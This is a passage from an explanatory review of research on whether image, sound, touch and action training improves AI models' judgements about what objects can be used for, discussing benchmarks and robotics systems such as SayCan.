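GPT-4 matched people better than GPT-3.5 did, but it was also newer and had different training text and tuning. Xu and colleagues therefore looked for a pattern that only images would explain, which was a larger advantage for GPT-4 on ratings more closely related to sight. They measured how closely each type of rating was related to sight by correlating it with sight ratings, using people's responses. The correlation was 0.69 for how easy a word is to imagine, for example, but only 0.01 for taste.

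GPT-4 improved most on the ratings related to sight, and how strongly a rating was related to sight accounted for 70% of the variation in its improvement. For Gemini's improvement over PaLM, the figure was 26%. A model that had improved equally at everything wouldn't show this pattern, so the pattern is evidence that training on images had an effect.

Their comparisons with individual people fit the explanation less well. The next table shows, in standard deviations, how much more closely people agreed with one another than with the model. A negative figure means that they agreed more closely with the model.

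| Rating | GPT-3.5 (text) | GPT-4 (text and images) | PaLM (text) | Gemini (text and images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | 1.44 | −0.47 | 2.10 | 1.79 |
| Touch | 1.25 | −0.43 | 3.98 | 3.84 |
| Taste | 2.79 | 0.05 | 5.46 | 5.03 |
| Smell | 2.26 | 0.30 | 4.85 | 4.22 |
| Hand and arm | 1.16 | −0.40 | 2.19 | 1.85 |

On this measure, GPT-4 improved more on taste than on any other rating, although pictures seem unlikely to teach a model much about taste. Across all 18 ratings, the size of its improvement has a rank correlation of about 0.51 with closeness to sight, but about 0.87 with how far GPT-3.5's ratings had been from people's. The second correlation is bound to be fairly high, because a larger gap leaves more room for improvement, but we'd also expect it to be high if GPT-4 was simply a better model.

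Gemini's results also weaken the explanation, because its answers about sight were less like people's than GPT-3.5's were, even though Gemini had trained on images and GPT-3.5 hadn't. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed comparably to GPT-4. If it matched GPT-4 on sight in particular, newer methods and more text can produce the same improvement without images.

Some of the low scores may also come from how models use a rating scale. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, tested GPT-4o mini, which can take images. The correlation between its sight ratings and people's was −0.08, the worst of the 11 sensory and motor ratings. The researchers then trained it on people's ratings of about 2,400 English words, without any pictures. On the test words, its correlations rose above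 0.8 for seven of the 11 ratings, and the lowest was 0.56. Training only on Dutch sensory ratings also improved its English ratings, including those for bodily actions.

GPT-4o mini probably already had much of the information about which English words involve the legs, and learned from the Dutch ratings of smells and sounds how to express it as a rating. It is hard to see how those ratings could have taught it the information itself. When Wu and colleagues instead trained the model on human judgements in a question-and-answer format, its ratings improved much less. A model's score on a rating task can therefore be a poor measure of what it has learned, whether or not it was trained on images.

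### How far text alone can go

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, came to a more favourable conclusion about text. They gave LLaMA 3 70B, a text-only model, descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite", along with examples showing that it should answer with the word described. With 24 examples, it produced the right word 89% of the time. The researchers then compared the vectors that the model had computed from the descriptions with people's judgements.

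The vectors predicted people's ratings of particular features, such as how fast or how large different animals are, with a median correlation of 0.82 across 52 sets of ratings. They did less well at predicting which of three pictured objects people would pick as the odd one out, and were right 52% of the time. Guessing would give 33%, and disagreement between people limits any method to about 68%. The vectors differed most from people on colour, followed by texture and shape.

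The two studies are compatible because they tested different things. Xu, Peng and colleagues asked models how strongly people experience things through each sense, while Xu, Zhang and colleagues looked for information about objects inside the model, whether or not the model would use it in an answer. A model could be good at ordering animals by size and bad at rating how much people experience them by sight. Ordering by size is the more useful ability for judging affordances. The gaps in texture and shape are more worrying than the gap in colour, because texture and shape affect how well a person can grip something.

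The LLaMA study did not include a vision-language counterpart, so it can't show what training on images would have added. Such training may add something, since *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (2024) reports that vision-language models tend to match people's brain responses to concepts better than their language-only counterparts do, even when neither is given a picture. But a closer match to brain responses doesn't necessarily mean better answers about what objects can be used for.

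Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, found a large difference between what models can rate and what they produce freely. They asked 21 models to list properties or situations that come to mind for abstract words such as "justice", then sorted the answers into types, such as emotions, social matters and things people sense or do. The best model's pattern of answers correlated with people's at 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between groups of people. Models gave more word associations than people did, and fewer answers about feelings.

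When the models instead rated words for qualities such as emotion and touch, the best correlation was 0.76, not far below the human figure of 0.87. Larger models were better at rating but not reliably better at listing properties. The 21 models included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were trained on images, so such training had not closed the gap with humans.

Abstract words have little to do with objects, but a similar gap could affect a model's answers about what objects can be used for. A model might correctly rate the tip of a key as sharp, yet not suggest the key when somebody needs to open a box. GPT-4 showed the opposite gap on NEWTON, where it did much better at choosing objects for a situation than at rating their properties.

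### Newer pairs

Training on images might help a model use what it already knows. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) compared text-only models with counterparts that had further training on images and text. The vision-language models often did better on written questions that depended on knowing which categories things belong to, such as that a dog is an animal. But in further tests, Qin and colleagues found no significant difference in the models' knowledge of the categories. The models differed in how they represented questions that involved related categories, which suggests that the extra training had improved how the vision-language models applied their knowledge.

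If the same is true of affordances, training on images could raise a model's score on written questions without teaching it anything new about objects. It would then be hard to say that the model needed the images, since practice on written questions might have the same effect, as it apparently did for FLAN-T5.

However, training on images doesn't always raise the score. Chlapanis and colleagues compared the text-only Qwen3 with its vision-language version, Qwen3-VL, on their rating task. At 4 billion parameters, the correlation with people's ratings was 0.51 for the text-only model and 0.46 for the vision-language model. At 8 billion, the correlations were 0.70 and 0.52. The vision-language models' lists of properties were also slightly less like people's.

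Training on images changes the same parameters that store what a model learned from text, so it could damage some of that knowledge. But Qwen3 and Qwen3-VL may also differ in the text they were trained on and how they were tuned, and Chlapanis and colleagues call the comparison suggestive, not causal. Yang and colleagues compared 30 models on written questions about all the senses and likewise found that the vision-language models did no better than the text-only ones.

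Chlapanis and colleagues point out that the leading models of 2026 learned from images as well as text and have no text-only counterparts, so nobody can make this comparison cleanly with them.

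## When does a picture of the object change the answer?

Training on images can teach a model what umbrellas are usually like, but if somebody has removed the cloth from a particular umbrella, the model needs a picture or description of it along with the question.

A picture adds little to a question about a general affordance, such as whether kettles can boil water, because the object's name is enough to answer it. A picture can matter for a particular affordance, because this kettle's cord may be cut, a bench may be too wet to sit on or a wardrobe may be blocking a door. It can also matter when the question is where to act on an object. For example, a picture shows which way a kettle's handle is facing, which can't be known from the name.

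When an object's state is in doubt, a picture changes the best answer only if it outweighs what is usually true. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 5% of mugs leak, so the odds are 19 to 1 that a mug can hold coffee. A photograph of one mug shows a dark line. If such lines appear in photographs of 80% of leaking mugs and 2% of intact ones, the line is 40 times as likely on a leaking mug. The odds are then 40 to 19 that this mug leaks, a probability of 68%, and the best answer to "Can this mug hold coffee?" changes from "yes" to "no". In blurry photographs, shadows might produce a similar line on 10% of intact mugs. The line is then only eight times as likely on a leaking mug, the probability of a leak is 30%, and the best answer is still "yes". A model is therefore sometimes right to answer from what is usually true despite the picture, but not when the picture is clear.

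### Pictures added to written questions

GPT-4o gained only two points when Gjerde and colleagues showed it ordinary objects instead of naming them. A picture might help more when a weaker model has missed something in text. Park, Kim and Lee (2026) tested this in *Enhancing Zero-shot Commonsense Reasoning by Integrating Visual Knowledge via Machine Imagination* by giving language models pictures with written questions. In one of their examples, about how to butter toast, a picture might help a model work out that butter is usually too solid for dipping.

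Their system, Imagine, generates a picture from the question and gives each possible answer two scores. One measures how probable the text is under the language model, and the other measures how well the text matches the picture. Imagine turns each set of scores into probabilities and combines them as (1 − λ)*P*(text) + λ*P*(picture), where λ is the weight given to the picture. The researchers used the best λ for each test, which favours their system. The table compares its PIQA scores with those of CAR, an earlier text-only method for training the same language models.

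| Language model | CAR, text only | Imagine, with generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 68.2% | 58.9% |
| RoBERTa | 73.2% | 72.3% |
| DeBERTa | 78.6% | 80.7% |

Only DeBERTa did better with pictures. A larger and cleaner training set raised its score to 81.4%, 2.8 points above CAR, but most of that gain may not have come from the pictures. Trained only on questions from the same collection of everyday facts as CAR, with generated pictures added, Imagine scored 79.0%, 0.4 points above CAR. The other 2.4 points came after the researchers added questions from two collections of real photographs and removed implausible items, which changed the text as well as the pictures.

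Park and colleagues also counted how often pictures led to right and wrong answers. On PIQA, pictures helped in 26.9% of cases and hurt in 8.1% for the DeBERTa version, but helped in only 3.4% and hurt in 2.7% for the RoBERTa version. The difference of nearly 19 points for DeBERTa overstates what pictures add to a good text-only system, since Imagine beat CAR by only 2.8 points. Pictures that showed only part of what a question described didn't change the answer. Unrealistic pictures could lead to wrong answers, often when the question was long.

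Using an existing photograph instead of generating a picture lowered the PIQA score by only 0.1 points and cut the time per question from about 21.5 seconds to less than a second. In the same comparison, the text-only Mistral 7B, which has about 16 times as many parameters as DeBERTa, scored 83.0%. A better language model can apparently make up for the lack of pictures.

An older experiment also found small benefits. Sileo (2021), in *Visual Grounding Strategies for Text-Only Natural Language Processing*, measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. For text from Wikipedia and books, retrieving 16 related pictures lowered perplexity from 8.7 to 8.5, but retrieving one raised it to 9.0 or 9.1. Sileo also tried generated pictures but dropped them because the results were inconclusive.

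Showing the model 16 pictures of other scenes lowered its perplexity on image captions from 7.6 to 4.6, as much as showing it the picture the caption described. The model must have been using general information about such scenes, which is all that retrieved pictures, or generated ones like Text2Afford's, can supply.

### Where to put your fingers

A text-only model can answer that a person should hold a wine glass by the stem, but it can't mark the stem in a photograph. *Affordance-R1* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a vision-language model to do this. Given a photograph and a question, such as where to place a thumb and forefinger to pour wine into the glass, the model reasons in words, then gives the coordinates of a box around the right part and a point inside it. A separate program, SAM 2, uses the box and point to identify the part's pixels.

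For each training question, the model wrote eight answers. Each answer earned rewards for writing out its reasoning and then checking it, for placing boxes and points close to the correct ones, for giving the right number of boxes, and for naming the right affordance. The training compared the eight reward totals by subtracting their average from each and dividing by their standard deviation, then made the better answers more likely.

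The researchers scored the marked regions by intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels that the marked and correct regions share divided by the number in at least one of them. If each region covers 1,000 pixels and they share 800, the IoU is 800/1,200, or 67%. The table compares Affordance-R1 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it was built from. Affordance-R1 was trained on ReasonAff but not on the other two datasets.

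| Dataset | Average IoU, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Average IoU, Affordance-R1 | IoU of at least 50%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | IoU of at least 50%, Affordance-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonAff | 25.18% | 67.41% | 26.00% | 74.50% |
| UMD | 33.21% | 49.85% | 25.17% | 53.35% |
| AGD20K | 20.28% | 31.78% | 15.49% | 20.49% |

The method does much worse on unfamiliar datasets. On AGD20K, only about a fifth of the regions reached an IoU of 50%. Even on ReasonAff, most of the improvement came from basic training in marking regions. The model still averaged 60.58% when training gave no points for rechecking, naming the affordance or giving the right number of boxes.

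Rewording the questions also helped. ReasonAff uses photographs from an older dataset whose questions often named the part, such as the stem of a wine glass. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite them as questions about what someone wants to do. Training on the new questions instead of the old ones raised the average on UMD from 44.37% to 49.85%. Some of the difficulty therefore seems to be knowing which part to look for, and text can help with that. Finding the part still requires the photograph, or a description precise enough to give its coordinates.

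Outlining the correct part of an object doesn't show that the action will work. A model could get full marks for outlining a pan's handle even if the handle is hot or loose. Full marks also wouldn't show that a robot could use the outline to pick up the pan.

### Every right use and no wrong ones

*Affordance Benchmark for MLLMs* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 vision-language models on what people can do with the objects in pictures. Its test, A4Bench, has 1,282 questions about inherent properties, such as the shape or material that lets a person grasp something. Another 718 cover cases where appearances mislead or where what people can do with the object depends on time, culture or the individual. For example, a pillow may look like a fire hydrant, wet concrete can be walked on once it cures, and a stroller seats a baby but not an adult. The questions refer to "this object" instead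 of naming it, so the model has to recognize it from the picture.

A question can have several right answers, and the model isn't given the number. One question, apparently about a compass, includes options such as finding a direction, measuring precise time and drawing accurate circles. The main score is exact match, which gives credit only for choosing every right option and no wrong ones. The table also includes two less strict measures.

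| Who answered | Exact match | Options judged correctly | Right options chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best person | 85.34% | 92.81% | 94.16% |
| Worst person | 81.25% | 90.27% | 91.71% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 18.05% | 60.28% | 39.03% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17.63% | 59.89% | 37.74% |
| Random guessing | 5.55% | 51.64% | 57.81% |

Exact match is a strict measure, but it doesn't explain the whole gap, since Gemini 2.0 Pro, the best model, also judged individual options only a little better than chance. This was partly because it chose too few options. About 68% of the options it chose were right, but it found only 39% of all the right ones, which is worse than guessing. The people had practised on sample questions, so they knew that several options could be right, while the models were given no examples. A few examples might have raised the models' scores without improving their knowledge of what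 objects can be used for.

The choice of questions also widened the gap between models and people, as it had on PIQA. Experts kept revising each question until a model got it wrong, but they did not do the same with people.

The overall score combines very different results on different kinds of question. The published percentages imply that 187 questions were about misleading appearances. Random guessing scored 45% on these, and Gemini 2.0 Pro got 126 right, more than a third of its 361 exact matches on the whole test. On 203 questions about differences between individuals, it got nine right, or 4.43%, while people scored between 76% and 82%. With a stroller, for example, a model has to consider who wants to sit in it as well as the size shown in the photograph.

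The researchers didn't report a version with the object's name added or the picture removed, so we can't tell whether a model that fails the compass question didn't recognize the compass or recognized it and still chose badly. The models date from October 2024 to April 2025, and far stronger ones have since replaced them, so the 18% figure doesn't measure what current models can do.

### Does the question need the picture?

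If models can answer a picture test from the words alone, the test doesn't measure how well they see. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) checked for this problem in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, using 540 images from existing benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four new questions for each image. It could use existing questions about the image for three of them, but had only the image for the hardest.

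The researchers then gave six open-weight models the questions without the images. Accuracy fell to between 1% and 9%. On the original questions, the same models scored between 40% and 69% with the image and between 5% and 9% without it. So answering these questions did require the picture, and the models used it at least some of the time.

A model that scores poorly without the picture may still sometimes ignore the picture when it has one. If a photograph shows a black banana and the model answers "yellow" because bananas usually are, it will be wrong with or without the photograph. Singla and colleagues interpret lower scores on the new questions as a sign that models rely on wording and prior knowledge. But the new questions were also harder, and some of the answers were unreliable. Reviewers corrected 42.8% of Gemini's answers to the questions it had written from the image alone.

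On two of the new sets of questions, models were about 18 points more accurate when they were also given simpler questions and answers about the same image. These additions may have given away part of the solution, but the gain suggests that a few written observations can replace some of what a model fails to get from a picture.

Training also helped. The researchers rewarded a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, for correct and properly formatted answers while keeping its image-processing component unchanged. Its score on the hardest questions rose from 21.5% to 39.3%. Some of that gain may come from better formatting, but the model also improved on images from other sources. The unchanged component must already have been passing on visual information that the language model wasn't using well.

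### Black bananas and burning ice

When an object is damaged, a model has to accept what the picture shows, even if it is unusual. *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) introduces ContraSense, a test built from generated pictures of things that contradict common sense, such as a black banana, a cat taller than a building and a burning ice cube. Each picture comes with six multiple-choice questions about things such as the objects' colours and number, how they relate to each other and what is strange about the scene.

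GPT-4.1, the best of the eight models tested, scored 60.03%, while people scored 96.04%. A picture counts as correct only if all six answers are right, so these scores are lower than the share of individual questions answered correctly. If errors were independent, GPT-4.1 would need to get about 92% of individual questions right to score 60%, and people would need about 99% to score 96%.

GPT-4.1 scored 86.08% on ordinary pictures and 26 points lower on strange ones. That drop probably overstates how much models depend on expectation, because the questions changed as well as the pictures. For ordinary pictures, a commonsense question replaced the one about what was strange. Models still answered it correctly more than 95% of the time on average when the researchers replaced the pictures with random noise. One of the six questions about each ordinary picture could therefore nearly always be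 answered without seeing it, which made the drop larger.

Some errors came from the multiple-choice format. GPT-4.1 favoured the first three options and was about half as likely to choose the last as the first, after adjusting for where the right answers were. That preference is unrelated to the object in the question. A more direct test would count how many wrong answers were the *usual* ones, such as "yellow" for a banana.

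The pictures most relevant to affordances show an object whose function or state is wrong, like the burning ice. Six of the eight models did worst on these, and GPT-4.1 scored 45.45%, compared with 59% to 62% on the other kinds. This suggests that models may also misread pictures of damaged objects, such as a cracked mug or a cut cord, although the questions were about what the pictures showed, not what anyone could do with the objects. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, so newer models may do better.

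### What current models still misjudge

The leading models of late 2026 answer simple questions about pictures well, though not perfectly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people but that at least one earlier model had got wrong. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of all the questions correctly on a single try.

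Claude Fable 5.2 attributed 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models to errors in visual perception. The figure was 72% using a second model's labels. Since 58% of the questions came with an image, these results imply that the error rate was at least about twice as high on questions with images as on those without.

Most perception errors were about position or number. Misjudging a position, direction or path caused 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting caused 23%. Only 8% came from a model answering the familiar version of a question and missing a changed detail or false premise. Expectation therefore seems to be a smaller problem than simple misperception, at least on questions that, unlike those in ContraSense, weren't designed to make what a model expects conflict with what it sees.

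Kelly and colleagues found that more reasoning helped Gemini 4 Carbon much less with pictures than with symbols. Their score counts a question as correct only if the model answers four versions of it correctly four times each. Raising the model's reasoning effort from low to high increased this score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. If a model misreads where the crack in a pictured mug ends, reasoning about mugs for longer won't correct that error.

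Only four of the 136 groups of questions were about commonsense and physical reasoning, so the exam measures seeing much more than judging affordances. *HumanSightBench* (2026) has a similar aim and contains 2,876 visual questions that people find easy but can't answer from general knowledge alone. It also reports consistent weaknesses in models. Such weaknesses could affect how models judge affordances that depend on position. For example, whether a wardrobe blocks a door depends on which is in front. Kelly and colleagues found that 16% of the failures they examined involved objects that were partly hidden, overlapping or drawn over.

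### The same scene in a picture and in words

Researchers can test whether a model needs an image or just the information in it by presenting the same scene as a picture and as text. *DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) does this with drawings of chain reactions on a grid. A pushed ball sets off ramps, seesaws, pendulums and dominoes, and the model has to predict which of several people will be hit. The written version replaces the drawing with the exact shape, material and position of every object.

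The scenes come in pairs that differ in one small detail. In one pair, a ball drops into a bucket on a seesaw. It tips the seesaw when the counterweight is 1.25 squares wide but not when it is 1.5. The outcome for one person differs between the two scenes, so a model that predicts the same outcome in both scores 50% for that person. The table shows how three Claude 5.5 models did on 124 scenes.

| Help given | Drawing | Written geometry |
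|---|---|---|
| None | 57–59% | 60–64% |
| The deciding calculation and the quantities it needs | 82–91% | 79–86% |

The format made little difference, and with 124 scenes a gap of a few points could easily be due to chance. Ferrara concludes that misreading the drawings explains few of the errors, and that the models mainly fail to find and carry out the right calculation.

However, the test could easily miss a perception problem. Without the hint, the models scored close to 50% even with exact coordinates, so reading the drawing perfectly could hardly have raised their scores. With the hint, they had less need to read the drawing because they were given the important quantities. Models that can do more of the calculation themselves would make a better comparison, such as GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which were right about 75% of the time from drawings alone on the full set of 854 scenes.

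*DominoBench* also gives written descriptions an advantage they don't have with ordinary objects. A program built each scene from coordinates, so a complete description already existed, whereas nobody has a list of coordinates for something like a carved chair back.

Models do solve far fewer physics problems when information is moved from the text into an image. *SeePhys Pro* (2026) tested models on problems they had already solved in the least visual version. When the same information was in the image, GPT-5.4 solved 64.8% of them and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 57.4%. Some of this loss would occur even if the format stayed the same, because a model that solved a problem partly by luck may fail it the next time. Repeating the least visual version would show how much of the loss is due to luck.

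Models may also reason less when the input is a picture. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) compared written questions with pictures of the same text. It concludes from more than 5,000 failures that models could read the pictures but wrote shorter answers and skipped steps. Training a model on the pictures paired with its own reasoning from the written versions closed the gap between the two formats. Real photographs are harder to read than pictures of text, so this explanation may not apply to them.

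Models seem to depend heavily on the words that accompany a video. *InPhyRe Discovers* (2025) gave models example videos from which they could infer an unusual physical law. Almost all the models did significantly worse when the examples had no written questions and answers.

A researcher could separate these problems by asking the model to describe the photograph of the cracked mug before judging whether the mug will hold coffee. If the description leaves out the crack, the model probably missed it. If the description mentions the crack but the model still answers "yes", a sharper photograph won't help, because the model has already detected the crack and failed to take it into account.

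## Is sight enough, or do some affordances take touch and action?

A steel kettle looks the same whether it is full or empty, but someone with a weak wrist may be able to lift it only when it is empty. A locked door can look exactly like an unlocked one. A person can tell the difference by lifting the kettle or pushing the door, but not by looking at a sharper photograph. A model trained on pictures may therefore have some of the same gaps as a model trained on text.

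### What a photograph leaves out

Weight depends on volume and density. A solid cube with 10-centimetre sides weighs about half a kilogram if it is pine and nearly 8 kilograms if it is steel. If a photograph shows the grain of the wood or the shine of the metal, anyone familiar with pine and steel can tell which cube they could throw, but the cubes look alike if both are painted white.

The usual reply is that people and models can infer hidden properties from an object's material and kind. This works most of the time, because fridges are nearly always heavy and steel rarely looks like pine. Text is also a good source for the inference, since an engineer's handbook lists the densities of materials more precisely than anyone could judge them by hand. But the inference gives only what is typical of a material or kind of object, so it doesn't help with the kettle or the locked door.

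Some properties become visible once an object moves. In *WorldBench*, Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues (2026) filmed real objects in motion and calculated physical quantities from the videos. They estimated the viscosity of honey at 13.8 pascal-seconds, against a reference value of 14.1, and the coefficient of friction at 0.35 for wood and 0.93 for rubber. A block already sliding down a slope will come to rest if the tangent of the slope's angle is less than this coefficient, which means slopes below about 19 degrees for the wood and 43 degrees for the rubber. The videos therefore contain the information needed to choose a surface for a ramp, but someone had to set the objects moving to produce it.

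Watching a lot of video does not seem to give a model these values. Upadhyay and colleagues also gave video-generating models the opening frames of a scene and compared their continuations with what should have happened. The models included versions of Nvidia's Cosmos, which learned from more than 100 million clips. In the generated videos, a ball tended to follow a plausible curve but accelerate at the wrong rate. In simulated scenes that tested principles such as support, the average overlap (IoU) between the predicted and correct outlines of objects was only 26% to 45%. These errors matter for training robots on generated video, but they matter less for most questions about affordances, because a model can be wrong about how fast a cup falls and still correctly predict that a table will hold it up.

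### Knowing by handling

Arthur Glenberg has argued since the 1990s that the meaning of an object or situation for a person is the set of actions that person could take in it, given their body, memories and goals. This view motivated the stories about Erik's wet feet. If Glenberg is right, understanding the word "chair" partly consists of being ready to sit, lean or climb. A picture of a chair would then give a model without a body no more of that readiness than the word does.

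Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) applied a similar argument to AI in *Experience Grounds Language*. They described widening scopes of experience from which a system might learn: a limited collection of text, the text of the whole internet, perception, action, and social life. One of their examples is whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. A system may learn from internet text that oranges and baseballs both roll. Perception adds information about how easily each one deforms, but it may mislead the system about how much force to use, because people treat baseballs much more roughly than oranges. They argue that only a system that acts can appreciate that an orange handles like a baseball, because the two are similar in weight and texture, but has a peel and squashes like a banana.

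However, that answer fits in one sentence, and anyone who has read the sentence can give it. Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues could reply that readers understand it only because they have held oranges. That may be true of people, but to show that a lack of such experience limits a model's answers, they would need questions that a system that has handled fruit gets right and one trained only on text gets wrong.

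Some of the psychological evidence for the embodied view has also weakened. In 2002, Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported that people judged a sentence such as "Close the drawer" faster when they responded by moving a hand in the direction the sentence described. A 2022 replication by 18 laboratories, which Glenberg and Kaschak co-wrote, found a combined effect of essentially zero. The embodied view doesn't depend on that one result. It also fits Xu, Peng and colleagues' finding that models' ratings matched people's poorly on bodily action, though those ratings weren't about affordances.

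### Adding sound, force and practice

A more direct test is to add another sense and measure what changes. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this with sound in PACS, a set of 13,400 questions about pairs of objects in videos. A tap or a scrape can reveal whether something is hollow, or whether a shiny surface is metal or plastic. People answered about 96% of the questions correctly with sound and about 90% without it. The best model scored about 70% with sound and 68% without. Sound therefore gave people information they couldn't get from the picture, but the model used little of it. Still, people's 90% score without sound supports the reply that hidden properties can usually be inferred by looking.

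Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) trained part of their model, PIGLeT, through interaction. A program took actions in a simulated house, and this part learned to predict what each action would do to the objects, for example that a thrown glass cup breaks and a plastic one doesn't. They then connected it to a language model. Given the objects and an English sentence describing an action, PIGLeT correctly predicted what would happen next more than 80% of the time, over 10 percentage points better than a text-to-text model about 100 times its size.

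PIGLeT is often a good example of why text alone is too little, but it is poor evidence that the missing ingredient is sight. Its main version received no images. It received each object as a list of attributes, such as its temperature and whether it was broken, and it gained from learning how actions changed those attributes. The simulator also had a limited list of objects and actions, and somebody had programmed how each of them behaved, including the rule that made cups break.

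Touch data is harder to collect than video because a sensor has to press against each surface. Fu, Datta and colleagues (2024) gathered about 44,000 pairs of images and touch readings and trained a model to describe how surfaces feel. The model did about 12% better than GPT-4V, which had only the images. But people wrote only a tenth of the dataset's descriptions. GPT-4V generated the rest from the images, so most of the touch descriptions were guesses based on sight. If those guesses were good enough to train on, much of what touch reveals about ordinary surfaces must also be visible.

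The gain is larger when the task is to do something with the object. *ForceVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added force readings from a robot's arm to a system that already used cameras and written instructions. Across five tasks, including inserting a plug and peeling a cucumber, average success was about 23 points higher than for a similar system without force readings. When a plug is almost in its socket, the gripper hides the pins from the camera, but the system can use the force readings to detect whether they have caught on the edge. This shows that force readings help a robot carry out an action. The 23 points don't measure a gap in what the original system knew about plugs, because nobody needs to feel a plug to know that it goes into a socket.

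### One cart, several robots

By Gibson's definition, what an object allows depends on who is using it, and a photograph of the object or a reading of its surface doesn't contain information about the user. Siva, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) accept this definition for robots in *What Objects Enable, Not What They Are*.

Their system, A4D, uses CLIP's vectors for pictures and words. For an affordance such as "movable", A4D takes the vector for the opposite description, *z*₀, and the vector for the affordance, *z*₁, and finds how far along the line between them a picture's vector *z* falls:

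λ = (*z* − *z*₀)·(*z*₁ − *z*₀) / |*z*₁ − *z*₀|²

λ is 0 for a picture at the opposite end and 1 for a picture at the affordance, and A4D outputs "yes" when λ is above one half. In an invented two-dimensional example, *z*₀ is (0, 0), *z*₁ is (4, 0) and a photograph of a cart is at (3, 2). Then λ is 12/16, or 0.75, so the cart counts as movable.

After training on labelled pictures, A4D was right 94.2% of the time for kinds of object and affordance it had trained on, while GPT-5.4 scored 78.9%. For affordances it had not trained on, A4D fell to about 60%, while GPT-5.4 scored between 82% and 85%. So training on pictures helped a lot, but only with the affordances it covered. Sixteen labelled pictures then raised accuracy on a new affordance from about 70% to over 92%.

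The formula contains nothing about the robot, so a cart with a λ of 0.75 counts as movable for both a forklift and a toy arm unless somebody relabels the pictures and retrains the system. This limits what Siva and colleagues can claim for their definition, but it would be easy to fix in words. A language model can take into account a sentence such as "The robot can push with a force of 20 newtons."

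Words are less useful for learning to move a new robot body. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes a model that was trained on images, text and robot data, then given practice data from two robots that were new to it. Its success rate rose from 6.7% with the least practice data to 53.3% with the most on one robot, and from 24.4% to 75.6% on the other. An earlier version of the model reached only 6.7% and 33.3% with that same largest amount of data, so what a model has learned beforehand also matters. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports that training on data from several kinds of robot let one model control all of them without extra tuning for each.

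### How SayCan chose what to do

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, an early and unusually clear way of combining a language model's knowledge with a robot's. The paper starts from the problem that a language model asked for help with a spilled drink might suggest a vacuum cleaner, even if there isn't one in the room or the robot can't use it.

The robot had a fixed list of skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". SayCan went through these steps:

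1. The language model, which had trained on text, got the person's request and estimated how probable each description was as the next step.
2. A separate program used the robot's camera to estimate the chance that the robot would complete each skill from where it was. The program had learned this from attempts that succeeded or failed.
3. SayCan multiplied the two numbers for each skill, and the robot carried out the skill with the highest product.
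4. SayCan added that step to the text and started again, until the most probable next step was to stop.

In this invented example, somebody has spilled coffee, and the sponge is wedged behind a heavy toaster.

| Skill | Useful next step? (language model) | Can the robot do it now? | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.060 |
| Pick up the paper towels | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.240 |
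| Pick up the mug | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.072 |
| Pick up the shirt | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |

If the robot relied on the language model alone, it would choose the sponge and fail to get it. If it relied only on the second estimate, it would choose the mug or the shirt. Multiplying the two estimates leads it to choose the paper towels, which are a little less usual than a sponge but within reach.

The second number is only the chance that the robot will *pick up* the paper towels, so it stays at 0.80 even if they are already soaking wet. The knowledge that paper towels absorb coffee comes entirely from text. Without paper towels, the robot would pick up the mug, since 0.072 is more than 0.060, although the mug is no help with the spill. The shirt would work, but the language model gives it a low score because people seldom write about mopping up coffee with a shirt, and the robot can't make up for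 that by being better at grasping shirts.

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 requests. In a mock kitchen, it planned the right steps for 84% of them and carried them out for 74%. Without the robot's estimates, which were learned from looking and acting, it planned correctly for 67%. A text-only language model was therefore enough for about two-thirds of the plans, and the estimates added 17 percentage points.

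### What the robots of late 2026 receive

SayCan kept the two kinds of knowledge in separate programs, but newer systems mostly combine them. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces Google DeepMind's latest controller as a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. The company pairs this kind of controller with a planner that observes the room, works out the steps, hands them to the controller and checks progress (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*).

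Inputs differ between systems. The first two rows describe systems closely related to Gemini Robotics 2.5 from July 2026, as listed by Google DeepMind (2026).

| System | Receives | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 (planner) | Text, images, video and sound | Text |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 (controller) | Text, images and numbers for the position of the robot's own body | Movements, as numbers |
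| Language models tested by Artificial Analysis | A written goal, a head camera and files from earlier practice | Code and commands that move the robot |

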